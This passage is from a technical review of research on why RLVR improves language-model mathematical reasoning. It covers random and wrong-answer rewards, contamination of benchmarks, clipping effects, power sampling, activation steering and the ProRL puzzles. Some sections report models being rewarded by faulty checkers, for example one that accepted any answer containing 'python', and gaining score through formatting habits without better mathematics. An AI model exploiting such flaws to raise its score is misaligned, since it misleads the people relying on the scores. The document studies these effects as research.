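| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers kept only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded rollouts that repeated it. They suggest that this reward carried some useful information, since many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones and a rollout had to reach a readable answer to be rewarded. A random reward has neither advantage, yet setting its probability to 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 also led to gains of 15 to 20 points, after a period in which accuracy fluctuated. When no answer earned a reward, the model didn't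 change.

The size of the gain is less certain than its existence. Random rewards added only about 6.5 points when measured from the higher starting score that Chandak and colleagues use. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter by one of the paper's authors, reports gains of 15.8 points from random rewards and 24.6 from correct ones, apparently from earlier runs. The untrained model is also very sensitive to its prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same researchers, reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text improved the untrained model's performance by 19.4%. If that figure is in percentage points, like those in their paper, it is nearly as large as the gain the paper reports from random rewards.

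The effect also depends on the model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every reward except the random one. Random and wrong-answer rewards did little to improve Meta's Llama models or OLMo2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. The two OLMo2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards. The other models seem to have less of whatever random rewards bring out in Qwen2.5-Math.

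### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues identified the habit of writing code as one likely candidate. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to generate the output itself. Asked for the distance between two points, it wrote a short program, followed it with the output 10.816653826391969, and correctly answered $3\sqrt{13}$. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training that pushed the model towards code could therefore raise its score without teaching it any mathematics. With random rewards, the share of answers containing code eventually reached 95.6%.

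The researchers also sorted the 500 problems by the method the model used before training and after 150 steps. Their group sizes and accuracies imply these net changes in the number of problems solved:

| Method before and after | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language, then code | +64 | +36 |
| Ordinary language both times | +16 | +62 |
| Code, then ordinary language | +7 | +32 |
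| Code both times | −9 | +14 |
| All problems | +78 | +144 |

With random rewards, most of the gain came from switching to code, and the model did slightly worse on problems where it had used code all along. Training seems to have made the model use its better method more often without improving the method. Correct rewards improved all four groups, and the largest part of the gain came from problems the model answered in ordinary language before and after training. Code use also rose early in that run, but fell as the model's reasoning in ordinary language became more accurate.

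A prompt can produce much of the same switch. When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% with no training, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. They also withheld rewards from answers that contained the word "python". The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-answer reward helped as much as before on MATH-500. The gains therefore can't come only from using code more often, and the researchers suggest that less repetition also helps.

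Rewarding a habit improves accuracy only if the habit tends to accompany correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty rewards, describes an arithmetic experiment in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing "python". Accuracy after training with this checker was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

### Why would a coin toss favour a habit?

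Shao and colleagues point out that random rewards under GRPO do not reinforce correct answers merely because most of the model's answers are correct. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so answers with below-average rewards are penalised. If most of the rewarded answers are correct, most of the penalised ones are too, and the average advantage of every answer is zero.

Gupta and Joshi give a more general version. Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones with probability $\rho^-$. The average reward is then

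$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward given and $r^*$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The factor in brackets scales the learning signal, and a coin toss makes it zero. In one experiment they cite, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors, but it learned nothing when half were reversed.

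The 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work. In the 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. Suppose earlier updates from the same batch of rollouts have already raised a token's probability above the upper clipping limit. Clipping then removes the upward push if the token's rollout has a positive advantage, but leaves the downward push if the advantage is negative. With random rewards the two cases are equally likely, so the average push is down. For the same reason, the average push is up when the probability is below the lower limit.

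The upper limit holds back rare tokens much sooner than common ones. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with probability 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore never limits the token's rise, and it pushes the probability back up only after a large fall. Over many updates, this could make the model's common habits more common.

To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, two of which allowed only one update per batch. None of these runs reproduced the rise in code use and accuracy over 650 steps. With other random seeds, runs without clipping sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. Clipping may make the gain more reliable, but doesn't seem necessary.

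Chen, Li and colleagues (2025, not the group behind the overtraining account) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the bias from clipping is too weak to teach a model anything useful. They derive an upper bound on this bias and conclude that clipping makes the model more confident in its usual answers, which doesn't by itself improve them. The bound grows as the probability of the least likely token shrinks, so it is loose for a real vocabulary.

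*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives more persuasive evidence by counting clipping directly in its own training runs, mostly on OLMo models. At least one token passed a clipping limit in about 0.24% of 434,000 steps. This never happened in an earlier set of 55 runs, some of which still improved, so random rewards can work without clipping. However, these runs made only one update per group of rollouts, which made clipping unlikely, and clipping may still contribute in setups like Shao and colleagues'.

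Even without clipping, updates that average to zero can have an average effect. Mao and colleagues show that for a smooth measure $f$ of the model's behaviour, such as the probability of using a certain method, the expected change from one random step is approximately

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla^2 f\; C\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $C$ is the covariance of the random updates and $\nabla^2 f$ is the curvature of $f$. Take a method that the model uses 1% of the time, and shift its log-odds up or down by one with equal chance. The result is 2.7% or 0.4%, which averages 1.5%. Random changes can thus make a rare method more common on average. But the sign depends on the curvature. The same shifts from 65% average only 62%, so this simple version can't explain Qwen2.5-Math's move to code.

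### Memorised test problems

*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the model's pretraining text. The researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. Llama-3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which was too new to be in Qwen's pretraining text, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen much of MATH-500.

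The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic expressions. Correct rewards steadily improved the model beyond their estimate of its ceiling before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that strong mathematical ability is not the reason random rewards help Qwen.

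That conclusion goes too far, because the new problems are also of a different kind from those in MATH-500. They are long calculations with answers such as 8586.00036544592. Even if the model has a better habit that random rewards can bring out on ordinary competition problems, it may not have one for these calculations.

Other tests give mixed support for contamination. On the 2024 AIME, random and wrong-answer rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 AIME, which came out after the model's training data ended, every reward except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This difference fits contamination, although each contest has only 30 problems. The Minerva results fit it less well. Given 60% of a Minerva problem, the model completed the rest exactly only 0.4% of the time, yet *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026)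 reports that Minerva and MATH-500 showed the largest changes in score after training with such rewards. Exact recall of the questions doesn't predict these gains well, although a model can memorise an answer without the exact wording of its question.

Yan and colleagues looked for memorisation inside the model. During training that rewarded wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's perplexity on the answers to MATH-500 fell, while its perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. The researchers interpreted the divergence in Qwen as a shortcut from a question to a stored answer. But any training that makes a model more accurate should lower its perplexity on the correct answers, whether or not it had memorised them.

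Yan and colleagues next copied internal activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy came back. In Qwen, recovery stayed high through layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Llama showed no such pattern. They conclude that the middle layers trigger retrieval of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to it. They also report that scaling particular neurons in these layers could strengthen or weaken the effect.

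Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked, and so memorised, if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would include any question it newly solved by writing code, so the experiments identify the parts of the model where training changed the answers more clearly than they show that those answers came from memory. Accuracy also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, and the same questions improved under correct, wrong and random rewards. Yan and colleagues suggest that this gain came from better formatting and unused ability, so even on their account memorisation isn't the whole explanation.

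### Do stronger models suffer less from random rewards?

Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, which doesn't depend on contamination. A random reward does harm when it reinforces a wrong answer or penalises a correct one. A more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance, so they argue that random rewards harm it less and are more likely to improve it. They report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen2.5-Math. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards brought no consistent improvement and sometimes made models worse.

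This account better explains why a strong model might lose little accuracy than why it would gain any, because the average advantage is zero no matter how accurate the model is.

Mao and colleagues tested the role of accuracy by training two versions of OLMo-2-7B on identical rollouts with identical random rewards. One version came from the end of pretraining. The other had also had 5 billion tokens of mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on a smaller, curated and task-focused mix of data. The test was a set of newly generated arithmetic word problems, and each row summarises 16 runs:

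| Model that wrote the rollouts | Model trained on them | Starting score | Mean gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The mid-training model gained more from either set of rollouts. Both models were trained on the same wrong answers with the same rewards, so the number of wrong answers accidentally rewarded can't explain why one model gained more than the other. That number may still help explain why the mid-training model's rollouts led to larger mean gains. The best scores give a very different impression from the means, since the run that reached 80.0% belongs to a group whose average ended at only 18.0%.

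### Random rewards as a probe

Mao and colleagues use random rewards to measure what they call reachability, the best average score that a model can attain through a stated kind of training within a stated budget:

$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0))\big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $\mathcal{A}$ is a permitted training procedure, $B$ is the budget and $J$ is the score after training. With purely random rewards, replacing the answer checker would provably leave the training run unchanged. Any gain therefore can't come from information in the reward about which answers are correct. But the prompts still describe the task, and the model can learn from them and from its own answers, so a gain doesn't prove that the complete ability existed before training.

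A model's current score can be a poor guide to how much training will improve it. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints each solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems. After training with correct rewards, the best of four runs reached 8.5% for one checkpoint and 55% for the other.

Random rewards took more pretraining to start helping than correct rewards did. After 34 billion tokens, neither reward raised the average score by more than half a point. By the end of pretraining, at 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards worked very well, but random rewards added only 4.3 points on average. Large gains from random rewards first appeared in mid-training. Five billion tokens into that stage, the mean gain was 26.8 points, but it came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The other four must have averaged 17% or less.

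The effect wasn't stable after that either. Over twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with gains above 10 points at only three checkpoints. This instability may be why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit in OLMo-2, though they also used different problems. Large gains appeared later in mid-training for OLMo-3-7B than for OLMo-2, while a smaller model, SmolLM2-1.7B, showed none at the checkpoints tested.

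Mao and colleagues define reachability as an average, so the best runs don't measure it. Picking the best of eight runs by score also reintroduces information about correctness. They calculate that this choice can provide at most three bits of information, but even one bit can be enough to tell an excellent run from a poor one.

Because the problems were new, the gains can't come from remembering their answers. The gains may still come from familiarity with the type of problem, since OLMo-2's mid-training data included similar word problems and the training questions from GSM8K. Another experiment suggests that much of the effect depends little on the training questions. Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and give the answer in a set form. In the best of 32 runs, the score on real problems rose from 20.5% to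 68.5%. When they made the whole prompt random, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

Training on meaningless questions can't have taught the model to solve them, but it could have strengthened a useful way of responding. Answers were limited to only 96 tokens, so a habit of reaching the number quickly might have helped. Mao and colleagues accept that the mechanism could be this superficial.

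### Gains that need correct rewards

Results from the OLMo-2 checkpoint taken at the end of pretraining are the clearest evidence that not all gains are of this kind. The checkpoint initially scored 2.5%. Correct rewards raised its score by an average of 79.5 points, with every run ending between 61.5% and 90.5%, while random rewards raised it by 4.3 points. The training objectives also differed in a small auxiliary term, but that is unlikely to explain a 75-point gap.

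A gain that requires correct rewards may still come from an ability the model already had. The checkpoint already solved a few of the problems, and each run used only 2,000 rollouts, so correct rewards may have reinforced a method that the model already used occasionally. Random rewards can't reliably do that, because they don't distinguish a rare correct method from the more common wrong ones.

The ICML 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers use random or wrong rewards as a control. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The 7.7-point difference is not a reliable measure of what correct rewards contributed, because the two runs improved in different ways. After 150 steps, switching from ordinary language to code accounted for 64 of the 78 problems gained with random rewards, but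 only 36 of the 144 gained with correct ones.

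## Reaching the same gains by sampling, steering or very small weight changes

If RLVR mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, a much smaller intervention should produce a similar gain. Researchers have tried changing only how they sample from the base model, adding a few directions to its internal activations, and training only a small part of its parameters.

### Power sampling

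Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, leave the parameters alone and draw answers from a sharper version of the base model's distribution. They raise the probability $p(x)$ of each complete answer to a power $\alpha$ and rescale:

$$p_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 4$, the value used in the paper, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method needs no training problems or checker.

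Lowering the temperature also sharpens the distribution, but one token at a time, without regard to what follows. Suppose first step A leads to a single solution with probability 40%, while first step B leads to three solutions with probability 20% each. With $\alpha = 2$, low-temperature sampling squares the total probability of each step, $0.4^2$ against $0.6^2$, and picks A 31% of the time. Power sampling squares the probability of each solution before adding them up, $0.4^2$ against $3 \times 0.2^2$, and picks A 57% of the time. Power sampling therefore favours a step that leads to one likely solution over a step that leads to several less likely ones.

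Nobody can compute the denominator, because it sums over every possible answer. Karan and Du therefore use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only ratios of probabilities. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and either keeps the rewrite or goes back to the old version. After ten such attempts the model adds another block, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The algorithm keeps a rewrite $x'$ of the current text $x$ with probability

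$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x\mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x'\mid x)}\right)$$

where $q$ is the chance of proposing one text from the other. Because the proposals already come from a temperature of $1/\alpha$, the probabilities of the individual tokens cancel. What remains is the ratio of two products, one for each version of the rewritten part, of the terms $Z_t = \sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t})^\alpha$, where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. $Z_t$ is 1 when the model is certain of the next token and smaller when it is unsure. So the algorithm tends to keep rewrites in which the model was more certain along the way.

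Karan and Du compare this with GRPO training on the MATH problems (all scores are percentages):

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (code) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA (science) | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
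| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovers about 87% of GRPO's gain for the two Qwen models. Low temperature alone recovers 67% and 54%, so much of the gain doesn't require power sampling. The comparison on Phi isn't informative, since GRPO made that model worse at code. Power sampling also keeps answers varied. With repeated attempts at MATH-500, it outperforms both GRPO and ordinary sampling from the base model, until the base model catches up at the largest $k$.

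This method requires extra inference on every question. With $N$ rewrites per block of $B$ tokens, an answer of $T$ tokens takes about $NT/4B$ times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, or 8.84 times for the average MATH-500 answer of 679 tokens. The multiplier grows with length, so at the same block size an answer of 6,500 tokens would take about 85 times as many. Later versions are faster. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrite mainly from points where the model's predictions are uncertain, and report speedups of up to 12.6 times with similar or better accuracy. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) avoids the repeated rewriting and reports a more than tenfold cut in waiting time.

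### Why it works, and where it stops working

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that practical samplers never get close to the power distribution. When they ran Karan and Du's algorithm, it increasingly got stuck on high-probability answers as $\alpha$ grew, much like a search that keeps any rewrite to which the model assigns a higher probability. Their accuracy tests used a different sampler, Power-SMC, which keeps a population of partial answers and copies the promising ones. It scored 70.6% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 63.1% for low-temperature sampling. A much cruder rule, which writes 16 answers in parallel and every 64 tokens continues only from the four to which the model assigns the highest probability, scored 70.0%.

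Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution directly, using the base model's own log-probabilities as the reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 75.4% at low temperature to 78.4%, but the base version collapsed into very short answers. These results weaken the theory behind power sampling more than the case for elicitation. Like power sampling, the cruder rule uses only the base model's answers and probabilities, so any gains it produces were already available in the base model.

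Power sampling helps much less on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models with GRPO and measured how much of each model's gain power sampling could recover. On MATH-500 it recovered 18%, 19% and 27%. These shares are lower than Karan and Du's 87% partly because Zhang and colleagues measured gains from sampling at a temperature of 0.6. That doesn't explain the whole difference, since Karan and Du's shares are still 61% and 70% when measured from low-temperature sampling.

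Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain from power sampling on the AIME. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 20.8% on the 2025 contest with ordinary sampling, 20.4% with power sampling and 26.3% after reinforcement learning. Across their AIME tests, power sampling raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. The acceptance rule may be partly responsible for the repetition, since a model that is repeating itself gives each next token a probability close to 1.

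Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, found the same contrast between easier and harder tests:

| Model and test | Before training | Majority vote of 16 answers, before training | Power sampling | After training with correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 58.3 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Minerva | 23.0 | 27.2 | 30.7 | 27.2 |
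| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 37.8 | 27.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 24.4 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, HMMT 2025 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 6.9 | 16.6 |

(HMMT is another American mathematics contest.) All of these models had already had instruction training.

Mittal and colleagues also rewarded models for writing answers that the starting model considered likely, whether or not they were correct. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 63.5% on MATH-500 at its best checkpoint but ended at 19.6%, although its training reward kept improving. The drop came from the objective, which can favor very short answers because every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1. When the researchers fixed the length of the text, the model ended at 60.0%. On the 2024 AIME, stopping early gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct about 40% of the gain from rewarding correct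 answers, but knowing when to stop requires some information about accuracy.

They conclude that the benefits of correct rewards go beyond sharpening. That is true if sharpening means favouring answers the base model already gives often, but RLVR can also sharpen towards correct answers. Suppose the base model gives the correct answer to a problem 10% of the time and the same wrong answer 90% of the time. Power sampling with $\alpha = 4$ cuts the probability of the correct answer to 0.015%, while the KL-penalised optimum with $\beta = 0.2$ raises it to 94%. Power sampling fails here because the model's confidence is a poor guide on problems it usually gets wrong, whereas RLVR uses a checker to identify correct answers. The base model could already give the correct answer, so this failure is not evidence that RLVR creates abilities.

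### How many samples is training worth?

With a checker available at the time of use, the base model can also match a trained model by making more attempts. If the base model solves a problem with probability $p$ and the trained model with probability $q$, the number of base attempts needed to match one trained attempt is

$$k = \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

A rise from 1% to 60% is worth about 91 attempts. Averages over a whole test give much smaller numbers, because they include many problems that the base model already solves fairly often. Zhang and colleagues published pass@k on 120 AIME problems for two Qwen3 models before and after GRPO. Interpolating between their values of $k$ on a logarithmic scale gives these rough exchange rates:

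| Attempts by the trained model | Equivalent base attempts, Qwen3-4B | Equivalent base attempts, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 13 | 26 |
| 16 | 41 | 63 |
| 64 | 122 | 120 |
| 256 | 251 | 231 |

The 4B base model needs 3.5 attempts to match a single attempt by the trained model, but at 256 attempts training gives no advantage. The base model's answers averaged 3,248 tokens and the trained model's 6,504, so matching one trained attempt would take only about 1.7 times as many tokens.

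All of this assumes a checker, which a user with an unsolved mathematics problem doesn't have. The natural substitute is a majority vote. Over the four AIME years, a vote among 16 answers from the 4B base model was right 16.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for a single answer from the trained model. At least one of the 16 answers was right on 30.0% of problems, but adding more answers to the vote would help only where the correct answer is already the most common one. On the easier tests in Mittal and colleagues' table, a vote among 16 answers is about as accurate as one answer from the trained model. RLVR does the search and the checking once, during training, where the answers are known.

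### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang and colleagues also tested which tokens in an answer produce the gain. They ran the 4B base model and its trained version on the same text. Where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they inserted the trained model's token, and otherwise they sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens. Pass@1 on the AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, which was 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval: 77% to 109%).

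One of those tokens had a large effect by itself. The trained model habitually opens with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word raised its score to 13.2%. The later replacements added another 5.2 points. They had to be the trained model's choices, since inserting the base model's own most likely token at the same kind of position gave only 14.7%. The trained model also writes "Wait" far more often than the base model, but forcing "Wait" at fixed trigger points cut the score to 4.5%. In successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording rather than words like "Wait".

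The combination also had better coverage than the trained model, with a pass@256 of 67.5% against 61.4%. The base model scored 61.6%, though the combination's lead over it could be due to chance. So it is possible to keep the trained model's useful choices while avoiding at least some of its loss of variety, but this requires running two models for every token.

Even 4% of an average 6,217-token answer is about 250 tokens, and each of them changes what the base model writes next. A weak student given 250 well-timed hints by a stronger one would also write most of the solution.

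### Steering, and what changes inside the model

Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. This pushes the model towards some behaviour without changing its parameters. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff et al., 2025) used steering and found, according to *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026), that directions for reasoning already exist in the base model's activations and that later training teaches the model when to use them. The failure of the fixed "Wait" rule is compatible with this, because the rule applies whether or not a check is needed.

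Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, took their steering vectors from the training run. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers label a feature by looking at the tokens where it is most active. Du and colleagues trained one dictionary on activations from both Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its GRPO checkpoints so they could follow the same feature through training.

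About ten features accounted for most of the change, which was largest in the late layers. Training strengthened features for arithmetic symbols, mathematical markup and the starts of new steps, and weakened features for the objects and units in a problem. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

Adding the strengthened features to the starting model had nearly the same effect as a short training run:

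| | Starting model | Steered | After short training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the required tags | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Any answer in the required tags | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Du and colleagues say in their abstract that steering recovers around 80% of the gain, though on these figures it slightly exceeds the trained model. The recovered gain is mostly in formatting. When they ignored the tags and checked only for a correct answer, steering changed accuracy modestly. They also found a small set of arithmetic features whose removal greatly reduced accuracy, while removing a matched set of formatting features had little effect.

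Longer training had a larger effect. Over another 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when answers were scored without regard to tags. The percentages are consistent with a test of 120 problems, which would make this a gain of 13 problems. Du and colleagues call it a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

To check whether such gains involve new abilities, Du and colleagues tested a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong when always choosing the most likely token, but right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. This is direct evidence of elicitation, but the problems were easy cases, since the base model's average success rate was already 23.5% and most of them were well within its reach. They did not run this test on the 13 or so problems gained in the longer run, where a new ability would have been more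 likely to appear.

The dictionary may also miss some changes. Du and colleagues say they built it from activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model begins to reason, so it might not include a feature that appears only in the middle of a solution.

Bangera and Gupta planted errors partway through solutions, in arithmetic that OLMo-2-1B had done correctly, for instance by adding 3 to a number. They then trained a simple classifier to detect the errors from the model's activations. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random flawed example above a random sound one, where 0.5 is chance. Across 13 checkpoints of RLVR, the AUROC for the add-3 error stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 with no clear trend. A second classifier, trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones, reached 0.93 at the final answer but was near chance at the reasoning steps. They conclude that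 RLVR changes the model's output but not its internal representation of reasoning errors.

The design is unlikely to detect an effect of RLVR. The first checkpoint comes after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and if this model changed as early as Du and colleagues' did, most of the change was over by then. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 points between the first and last checkpoints. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which Bangera and Gupta also take as proof that the knowledge was already there, but the rise amounts to three problems out of 128, and they have no model from before the RLVR run to compare with. A model could also learn to act on a sign of error that it had always represented, and this classifier would not detect the change.

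### Small updates and the information in a reward

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does change the model's behaviour through training, but only through a small correction to each weight matrix. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the trained version is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $W$ itself stays fixed. With $d = 4{,}096$ and a rank $r$ of 1, the correction has 8,192 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$.

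*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 post from the company Thinking Machines, argues that reinforcement learning needs little capacity because a reward supplies so few bits per episode, meaning per rollout. The limit is easy to work out. A reward of 0 or 1 with success rate $p$ carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit at a success rate of one half and about 0.011 bits at 1 in 1,000. The 5.3 million rollouts of R1-Zero could therefore supply at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were correct, or about 0.7 megabytes. Fine-tuning on written solutions can draw on every token. If each of the 800,000 samples in DeepSeek's distillation had 1,000 tokens, and each token supplied a single bit, the total would be 800 million.

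The limit applies only to what the checker contributes, and the gains from random rewards show that a model can change considerably without it.

Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) report another kind of small change, in which reinforcement learning updates only a small subnetwork of the model's parameters. An update to few parameters need not have low rank. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a change to only the diagonal alters one entry in 4,096 but can have full rank, while a rank-1 change can alter every entry. The count of unchanged parameters depends on the precision at which they are stored, since rounding can hide a very small update.

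### Why a small change can still create an ability

A very small weight change doesn't prove that a model already had the ability it shows afterwards. A division program with a mistake in one line may get every long division wrong, however often someone runs it. Correcting that line is a tiny edit, but it lets the program do something it couldn't do before.

The information limit doesn't rule out new abilities either. R1-Zero's rewards could have supplied at most 0.7 megabytes, roughly the size of a plain-text novel, and a new method of solving problems could fit in far less. The limit does make it unlikely that RLVR teaches a model large numbers of facts.

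To show that a base model already had an ability, researchers still have to find it in that model's own answers. With borrowed tokens, Zhang and colleagues' base model solved 19 problems that it had failed in all 16 attempts on its own. Judged on 16 attempts, the combination of models seems to have gained something new. But the base model could probably have solved many of the 19 with more attempts, since the share of the 120 problems it solves at least once doubles from 31% at 16 attempts to 62% at 256.

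## Long training runs and harder problems

Training has little opportunity to produce new abilities when the run is short and the problems are ones the model can already sometimes solve. In *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained for longer and included puzzles on which the starting model did badly. They report that on many tasks the starting model never produced a correct solution, however many answers they sampled, while the trained model had a pass rate of 100%.

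### What ProRL changed

ProRL started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so its base model had already learned from reasoning written by the far larger R1. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes ProRL's method as GRPO with several additions meant to keep the model exploring. One is separate upper and lower clipping limits, which can leave more room for the probability of rare tokens to rise. Another is dynamic sampling, which skips problems where all the rollouts succeed or all fail.

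The other two additions were a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model to the current model. Together they limit how far the model moves between resets, but not over the whole run.

Wu and colleagues re-tested ProRL's models with four of its eight authors. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests, with 32 answers per question, rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. The gain was 7 points each on MATH-500 and Minerva, and 13 to 14 points each on the AMC, the 2024 AIME and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. The average answer shortened from 10,422 tokens to 6,479.

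### Puzzles that seemed out of reach

The strongest claims of new ability concern Reasoning Gym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. ProRL's training data included Reasoning Gym puzzles, but its base model often didn't write answers in the format the checker required. For dice problems, the checker required a plain fraction such as 1/6, while the base model often used mathematical markup. In arc_1d, where the answer is a row of digits, wrong spacing could make a correct answer fail. So part of what ProRL learned on these tasks was how to format its answers.

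To separate this from solving the puzzles, Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions, made the checker accept more forms, and sampled each model many times. These are some of their results, in percent:

| Task | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Base, 1,024 attempts | ProRL, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0 | 18 | 48 | 100 |
| Graph colouring, hard version | 12 | 96 | 98 | 100 |
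| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0 | 88 | 41 | 100 |
| arc_1d | 1 | 4 | 46 | 58 |
| Leg counting | 4 | 28 | 40 | 30 |
| Family relationships | 14 | 84 | 100 | 88 |

(In graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match.)

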